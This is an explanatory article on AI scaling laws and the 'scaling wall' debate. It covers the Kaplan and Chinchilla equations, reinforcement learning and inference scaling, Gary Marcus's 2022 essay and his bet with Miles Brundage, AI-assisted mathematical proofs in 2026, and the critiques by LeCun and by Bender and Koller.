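# Will AI progress stall? Predictions of a scaling wall, what became of them, and how forecasters revised

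## Scaling laws and what it would mean to hit a wall

Scaling an AI model means improving it by using more parameters, data and computation rather than a new design. Much of the progress in language models since 2018 has come from scaling, and over the same period critics have predicted that it would stop producing worthwhile gains before the models could transform the economy or science. This point is usually called a scaling wall. Some forecasters, by contrast, expected transformative AI (AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution) to come early, and later changed their predicted dates.

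People use "wall" for at least three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers train language models and of scaling laws, the fitted equations that relate a model's size and training to its performance.

### Pretraining and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, software splits a huge body of text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter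 per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs roughly 6ND operations.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, and researchers average it over text that they kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. One that guessed evenly among 50,257 tokens, the vocabulary that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, would have a loss of 10.8. A 2026 OpenAI post about its pretraining uses the equivalent term log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Loss depends on the test text and on how the software cuts it into tokens, so one company's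 loss on code is not comparable with another's loss on web pages.

### The equation

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth power laws as parameters, data or computation grew. Under a power law, multiplying the resource by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's layout had little effect by comparison.

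They had made the case for scaling, but they also made an early numerical prediction of a wall by working out where their own equations had to fail. As computing power grew, their recipe used most of it for larger models and very little for extra text. At a large enough scale, the loss they predicted from this recipe fell below what so little text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that models of this type might reach their best possible performance there.

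The recipe called for too little data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold larger computing budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Part of the difference arose because the earlier work used a single learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a smaller model, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), with the same computing budget as an existing model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on the great majority of tests.

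Their equation for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the predicted loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure what a novelist will name a character). A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

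The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts and fitted the equation again. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20, in line with the two other methods in Hoffmann's paper. Rounding explained some of the discrepancy. The rest arose because the fitting program averaged errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, and they imply a ratio of about 20. Some of these values are still imprecise. The standard error on B, for example, is 1,293, more than half of B itself.

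Later checks mostly support the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held up under changes to the analysis. The exact form of the equation is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation, which cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two thirds on one full grid of training runs. Far outside the fitted range, however, the two equations did almost equally well.

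### Two tenfold increases

The table applies the corrected constants to Chinchilla, then to two scaled-up versions. Each version has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before, so it needs a hundred times the computation.

| | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations (6ND) | Distance above the floor | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.1567 | 1.9739 | |
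| After one tenfold step | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0690 | 1.8862 | 0.0877 |
| After two | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.0304 | 1.8476 | 0.0386 |

The second step lowers the loss by 44% as much as the first did, and a third would lower it by another 0.017. Each step removes a little over half of the remaining distance to the floor, so the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 7.2 to 6.6 and then 6.3, with a floor of about 6.2.

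The bottom row deserves little trust as a forecast because it extrapolates far beyond the runs used in the fit. Its remaining distance to the floor, 0.030, is also no larger than the standard error of the floor estimate, so it is impossible to tell from these constants how much room for improvement is left.

### Why loss does not name the abilities

Chinchilla and Gopher also show that loss is only loosely related to what a model can do. The corrected equation predicts losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a gap of under 0.03. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimiser and data mix, so the gap in loss may not account for all of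 the difference. The equation uses two numbers to predict an average loss over every kind of token, so it contains no information about particular subjects such as formal logic.

Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020, writing that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing which inventions produced it. Six years later OpenAI published measured loss curves for its own models and reported a similar pattern, in which nobody could have predicted the losses at which strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared. The company also expects that, near the floor, smaller falls in loss will come with larger gains in ability. That is a conjecture, and a developer has an interest in believing it. Still, the shrinking numbers in the table are not enough on their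 own to show that abilities will grow more slowly too.

### Reinforcement learning and inference scaling

After pretraining, developers now also spend computation on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In the version most relevant here, the model writes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored above average. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI notes that such reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, so the Hoffmann equation does not capture the gain.

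Reinforcement learning has its own fitted curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on them, mainly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and testing it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They describe the share of correct answers, R, as a function of the computation C spent on this stage:

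$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k is how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

This curve levels off, but its ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic of the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau under one recipe therefore doesn't show that the method has reached its limit. It is also hard to be sure that a ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating curve with a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling, and both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. Predictions from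 either held up to about twice the computation of those runs in mathematics, and less well in coding and planning.

Inference scaling means using more computation when a model answers rather than when it is trained, for example by having it write a longer chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024, brought the idea to wide attention. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's charts showed o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that the charts' horizontal axes were logarithmic. Returns therefore diminish here too, since each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor.

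### Three claims under one word

The input wall is the claim that developers will run out of something scaling requires, such as text, chips or electricity. The Hoffmann equation shows why a shortage of text would matter. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss never falls below 1.892, however large the model grows. Ten times the parameters with ten times the text gives a slightly lower loss, 1.886. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens. An input wall is the easiest of the three claims to check, since it concerns a quantity. The claim is wrong if developers keep using more of the input past the stated limit. It is also wrong, for practical purposes, if use of the input stays flat but models keep improving because developers have found a substitute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026),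 in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that data which models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world could be such a substitute for human text.

Scaling hits a price wall when returns fall so far that another round is not worth what it costs, even though every input is still on sale. Falling returns alone don't prove that this has happened, because they are built into all of these laws, as Kaplan and colleagues said from the start. How bad the returns look depends a good deal on the measure. Forethought calculates that on Kaplan's curve, halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. On the corrected Hoffmann equation, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss, because half the loss would be below the floor, but halving its distance from the floor takes only about 49 times the computation. Neither figure includes what a customer would pay for the better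 model, and Forethought grants that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores. Better algorithms also reduce the cost. Forethought cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that they cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, although this doesn't change the shape of the curve.

If developers paid for a series of larger training runs with revenue from earlier models, that would be evidence against a price wall. Investor spending is weaker evidence because it shows only that investors expect a return.

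The broadest claim is that there is a design wall, meaning that present methods cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) at any scale. AGI here means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ, and each critic's claim has to be tested against that critic's own definition. Failures of today's models cannot establish a design wall, since a larger model might succeed. A system of the same design would refute the claim by doing what the critic said the design ruled out. In practice, people then dispute whether the design is the same. Someone who wrote in 2020 that next-token prediction would never yield reliable reasoning can say that reinforcement learning was a new ingredient in a 2026 reasoning model, and that the model's success therefore supports the original point. This reply is sometimes fair, but it is much more convincing when the critic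 specified beforehand which additions would count as a change of design.

Some real limits are not walls of this kind. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves that every task has a ceiling on reliability, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. A request for a poem, for example, leaves out most of what would determine which poem the user wants. The ceiling is the same for every possible design, so it gives no reason to prefer another design over language models. For many tasks, a user can raise it by supplying the missing information.

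### What makes a forecast testable

Other people can check a forecast of any kind of wall only if it names a task, a date and a judge. The task needs a threshold, such as a score or accomplishment, that the forecaster says AI will never reach or will not reach by the date. The judge can be a person or a published scoring rule, as long as the forecaster cannot decide afterwards what counted. With inference scaling, the forecast should also specify how much computation and which tools the system may use, because the same model can pass with a lot of computation and fail with a little.

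A forecast about MMLU meets most of these conditions. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best score on the exam would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla's score of 67.6%, published in March 2022, exceeded both forecasts before either date. The prediction "Deep learning will soon disappoint" meets none of the conditions, and no result could have proved it wrong.

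After a missed forecast, a forecaster can ignore the miss, recalibrate, or abandon the theory behind the forecast. Recalibrating means changing the date, threshold or probability while keeping the theory. An MMLU forecaster who only raised the next year's number was recalibrating. Someone who had believed that predicting text could never produce exam knowledge, and dropped that belief after seeing the scores, would be abandoning a theory. Recalibration is often the right response, because a sound theory can come with a poor guess about speed, and forecasts made at 70% should fail three times in ten. It becomes suspect when the forecaster moves the threshold after every miss and never says which result would count against the theory.

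## Gary Marcus's 2022 wall essay and his ten-task bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks cannot produce trustworthy intelligence by themselves. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and every language model discussed so far was built this way.

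Marcus had written about a wall before. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. One of the optimists he had in mind was Andrew Ng, who had suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either then or soon.

### What the essay argued

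Marcus opened the 2022 essay with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, it had not replaced a single one. He argued that this was because deep learning recognises patterns, and is "at its best when all we need are rough-ready results". It goes wrong on outliers, which are cases unlike its training data. For example, a Tesla driving itself failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and an image classifier mistook an apple for an iPod because a piece of paper in front of the apple had "iPod" written on it.

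He then objected that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues measure word prediction, which is different from comprehension. He also pointed out that the laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had for computer chips. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". As evidence, he cited DeepMind's research on its Gopher model, in which scaling had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper that, on his reading, showed larger models becoming more fluent but no more trustworthy.

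The objection about measurement was sound, and Kaplan's team had said something close to it, but it doesn't support a forecast of a stall. If falling loss doesn't show that comprehension is improving, a plateau in loss can't show that comprehension has stopped improving. The Chinchilla results weakened the Gopher evidence that same month by showing that Gopher had trained on far too little text for its size. At least part of the apparent limit to scaling therefore came from poor training choices, although those results settle little about toxicity or truthfulness.

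Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbols. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a conventional program manipulates symbols with rules that apply whatever the symbols stand for. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program that follows the rules of algebra gets x = 14, and it works equally well with numbers nobody has tried. A neural network instead approximates the answer from examples. His main evidence was a 2021 competition on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, so players cannot memorise the map. A purely symbolic system beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

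He did not want to return to rules alone, which had done badly at recognising images and speech. He recommended "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)", and gave four reasons:

- Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and it would be wasteful to relearn it from scratch.
- Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better suited to complex reasoning, to large databases and to formal verification.
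- Neural networks are black boxes, so nobody can say exactly why they decide as they do.

Marcus counted AlphaGo and the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 as hybrids that already worked. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. He wrote that the growing interest in such systems gave him his first optimism about AI in 40 years.

In the essay, Marcus claimed that deep learning alone will not lead to general intelligence and, more hesitantly, that scaling was near diminishing returns in 2022. He did not specify when either claim should be judged, what score would settle it, or who would judge it.

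### Prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

The essay's best-remembered example came from tests of GPT-3 that Marcus had published in 2020 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They gave the model the start of a story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. The drink looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ended with "So you", and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus concluded that the model could not reason about the most basic everyday phenomena. He had published a similar set of failures by GPT-2 in January 2020.

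Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought these lists showed the opposite of what Marcus took from them. In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, he described a cycle in which a critic finds a simple task that a model fails and declares that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander wrote that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus conceded part of this, at least for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, writing that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but he denied that the underlying problem had gone away.

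Both sides can be right about the prompts. A later model's success on the juice story shows that scaling and further training could fix that error, so the error didn't prove a limit. The success doesn't show that the model reasons reliably about new stories, particularly since a published prompt can end up in the next model's training data. But if no fixed example counts against the diagnosis, examples can't test it. New tasks could test it, provided both sides agree on them beforehand.

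### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus had been offering similar bets for a while. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he wrote that AI might manage some of the items on his lists by the end of 2025 but doubted it would manage them all, and he noted that Elon Musk had not accepted his bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected fast progress, agreed to bet against him. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. They chose ten tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, leaving out those that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

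| | Task | Condition likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it and answer questions | Making up nothing that didn't happen |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | "Reliably" |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality | No obvious hallucinations |
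| 4 | Learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | "Almost any" game |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs | Not one invented case |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or for a non-expert | "Reliably"; gluing together existing libraries doesn't count |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books | Little or no human involvement |
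| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little or no human involvement |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Little or no human involvement |
| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | "Arbitrary" proofs |

If AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, the bet is fair to Brundage only if his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or about 91%. In an early 2025 copy of the Metaculus question on who would win, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. The same page lists a 90% forecast that AI would be able to do task 10 before 2030, so forecasters could doubt that AI would meet Brundage's deadline and still expect it to do the tasks later.

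A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with broad discretion. The panel will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, and the terms suggest a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. Ten completely separate systems would not satisfy the terms, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to task 10, Marcus and Brundage restricted it to proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics or can reach them with limited extra reading. The system must convert all 20 of 20 such papers, from different areas.

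### AI-written mathematics in 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote of the ten tasks in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*: "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK." Most of the evidence against this claim comes from mathematics, and most of it appeared after he wrote.

There was some reason to distrust announcements about AI and mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. By August 2026, results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covered ten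 open problems that OpenAI said Astra had solved, and cautioned that a valid Lean proof may still prove something other than the advertised claim.

The most relevant problem here is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In August, Anthropic asked its model Claude to work on the hypothesis and got a partial result about how many zeros satisfy it. In Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself.

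On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a different famous problem, about whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians had been getting close to the answer themselves when the proof appeared.

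Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Siobhan Roberts reported in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some papers later needed correction or withdrawal. The most admired result was a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. By 19 October human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

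On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He published no ordinary paper, only a Lean library of about 17 million lines. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which it builds.) They had checked four things:

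1. Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's library compiles without errors. Dozens of people had reproduced this.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent comparison tools agreed.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The third check addresses the usual worry about Lean proofs, that somebody has proved an easier theorem than the one claimed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdicts came from the checking programs, so the process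 was not circular. The proof could be wrong only if all of those programs missed the same error.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody had yet produced a version that people can read. Alberto Romero writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

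### Has any system passed a task?

These results bear on tasks 9 and 10, and less directly on task 6. Astra's own launch supplied evidence on task 4.

| Task | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 4. New video games | Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles | One family of puzzles is far from "almost any" video game |
| 6. Bug-free code | The Riemann library is 1,700 times the required length and compiled with no errors | An expert directed the work, and Lean checks every step, which ordinary software cannot count on |
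| 9. Major discoveries | The quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs | Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Alpöge steered the second proof |
| 10. Formalising proofs | Claude and an Anthropic employee put the August result into Lean; some of OpenAI's October papers also have Lean proofs | The developers chose these proofs, and the bet requires 20 out of 20 from different areas |

Marcus's sentence is hardest to defend on task 9, though Alpöge's role might disqualify the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced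 me near the finish line". Nobody outside the project can confirm this division of labour, although the checkers can confirm the theorem.

The quasi-Riemann proof is a better candidate. The problem was one of thousands that OpenAI gave its model, and the average result in the batch took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, far below the bet's suggested limit. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help they contained. The Navier–Stokes effort may have exceeded the computation limit, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computation for its attempt at the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

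A judge could still refuse to call a theorem a scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage put mathematics in a separate task, which suggests they had the natural sciences in mind for task 9. But their wording does not exclude mathematics, and a panel that accepted it as science would have good reason to pass task 9 on the October evidence.

The difficulty of task 10 depends on the word "arbitrary". A system that correctly converts 90% of suitable papers, with independent failures, would get through all 20 only 12% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 97% per paper to have an even chance. A system could therefore be useful to working mathematicians long before it met the bet's standard. None of the 2026 formalisations was a test of this kind. But Marcus's sentence also sets a stricter standard than the bet, because he wrote of tasks on which an AI has succeeded, while the judges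 will ask what is feasible. The task counts if a well-funded team could pass the 20-paper test within ten person-weeks, even if no team tries.

The word "reliably" has the same effect in tasks 2 and 6, and the bans on invention in tasks 1, 3 and 5 have nearly the same effect. A single legal brief, good or bad, can't show how often a system invents cases. Only repeated trials on new material, not anecdotes, could confirm or refute Marcus's sentence on these tasks. The judges will have to rely on taste for books and screenplays.

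Brundage cannot win the bet on mathematics alone. He needs AI to pass eight of the ten tasks, and four of them (7 to 10) are at the limit of human ability. If AI passed tasks 9 and 10 but failed to write prize-worthy books and screenplays, it would have to pass all six of the others. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (August 2026), Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra passed even five. He accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition for assuming that a model brilliant at mathematics would be brilliant at everything. He argued that mathematics is special because software can check the answers and generate endless correct training examples, and he granted that the same is true of code. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on novels than on theorems. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress on legal briefs, since a program can look up whether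 a cited case exists, although it cannot so easily tell whether the brief is persuasive.

### Do hybrid systems vindicate the essay?

Marcus believes that events since 2022 have proved him right. He told an interviewer in November 2026 that in late 2023 AI companies had stopped relying on larger models alone and begun surrounding them with conventional programming, as Infobae reported in *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). His favourite example is Claude Code, whose source code Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he described a 3,167-line component made up largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Neurosymbolic is the usual name for the hybrids he had recommended.

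Claude Code counts as a hybrid by the essay's own criteria. Marcus classed AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a network with conventional search, and Claude Code similarly combines a network with conventional code. He also named formal verification as a strength of symbols, and Lean gave mathematicians grounds to trust a proof too long for anyone to read.

His causal claim goes further than the leaked code supports. The code shows that Anthropic uses rules, but not how much of the improvement came from them and how much from better models. Separating the two would require running old and new models with and without the surrounding program. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, credits outside rules with correcting some failures, such as a model declaring a job finished without checking it. But the columnist also describes a division of labour quite unlike that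 of 1980s expert systems, in which the rules held the specialist's knowledge. In an agent, the model supplies the knowledge, while the program around it handles permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject.

A Tufts University study gives the case for hybrids firmer support because it compared the two designs directly. Marcus described it in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model for controlling robots. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The puzzle suits a conventional planner unusually well, so the gap may be much smaller on less structured tasks.

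While solving ARC puzzles, Astra wrote compact notes for itself, with codes for the objects and rules for the controls. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product should build and use symbolic models of the world, though he added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The notes are symbols in the essay's sense. But if the network learned to write them through training, the example also supports Marcus's opponents, who said that networks could acquire such abilities without engineers building them in. In the essay, Marcus recalled a similar case, a 2015 talk in which Hinton proposed something that looked to Marcus like a neural network implementing a stack, a standard symbolic device. Marcus took it as inadvertent confirmation that symbols are needed. On that reading, a network's failure and its success in learning symbols both count as evidence for his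 theory. The theory is testable only if Marcus says beforehand which symbolic parts engineers must supply.

Critics reply that readers in 2022 took away a simpler message, that progress was about to stall. They consider this the natural inference because the title uses the present tense, that deep learning "is hitting" a wall, and the examples were blunders by models of the time. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that GPT-4 came out about a year later and was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus has since told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". By February 2025 he was making the claim in that form, in a *Fortune* commentary whose headline included the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI".

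Marcus ended the essay by predicting progress from hybrids, and he never wrote that AI as a whole would stop improving. But he wrote that scaling might "already" be reaching its limits, and he cited the failures of GPT-3 and Gopher as signs of this. That was wrong as a forecast about the next few years of language models. His claim about design is still open, and the bet will not settle it, because its terms allow systems of any design. If a hybrid passed eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus would lose the bet but could still say that his theory was right.

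## Yann LeCun and the claim that language models need replacing

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His objection is narrower than that of Marcus, who wanted engineers to combine neural networks with symbols. LeCun thinks deep learning can reach human-level intelligence, but that language models, which learn mostly from text and write one token at a time, cannot. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, and that a model's small errors accumulate until a long answer is bound to be wrong.

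### Can a model learn about the world from text?

The linguists Bender and Koller made a careful version of the argument about text before LeCun did. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, defines meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because such a system is given only the expressions, they concluded that it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

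They illustrated this with a story. A and B, stranded on separate islands, chat over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the only thing A has. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer.

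In an appendix, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency. One of its five answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and a fifth contained no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, correctly answered all the two-digit addition problems it was given after seeing some worked examples. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence because developers train them further after pretraining, and Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training includes information beyond the text.

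Bender and Koller did not treat every success as a potential refutation of their broader thesis. Suppose a model trained on unconnected texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. They could also say that answering questions about bears may not require it. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, calls their scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". If so, the thesis is neither supported by GPT-2's bad answers nor refuted by a later model's good ones. Bender and Koller did expect a system trained only on text to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they never specified one.

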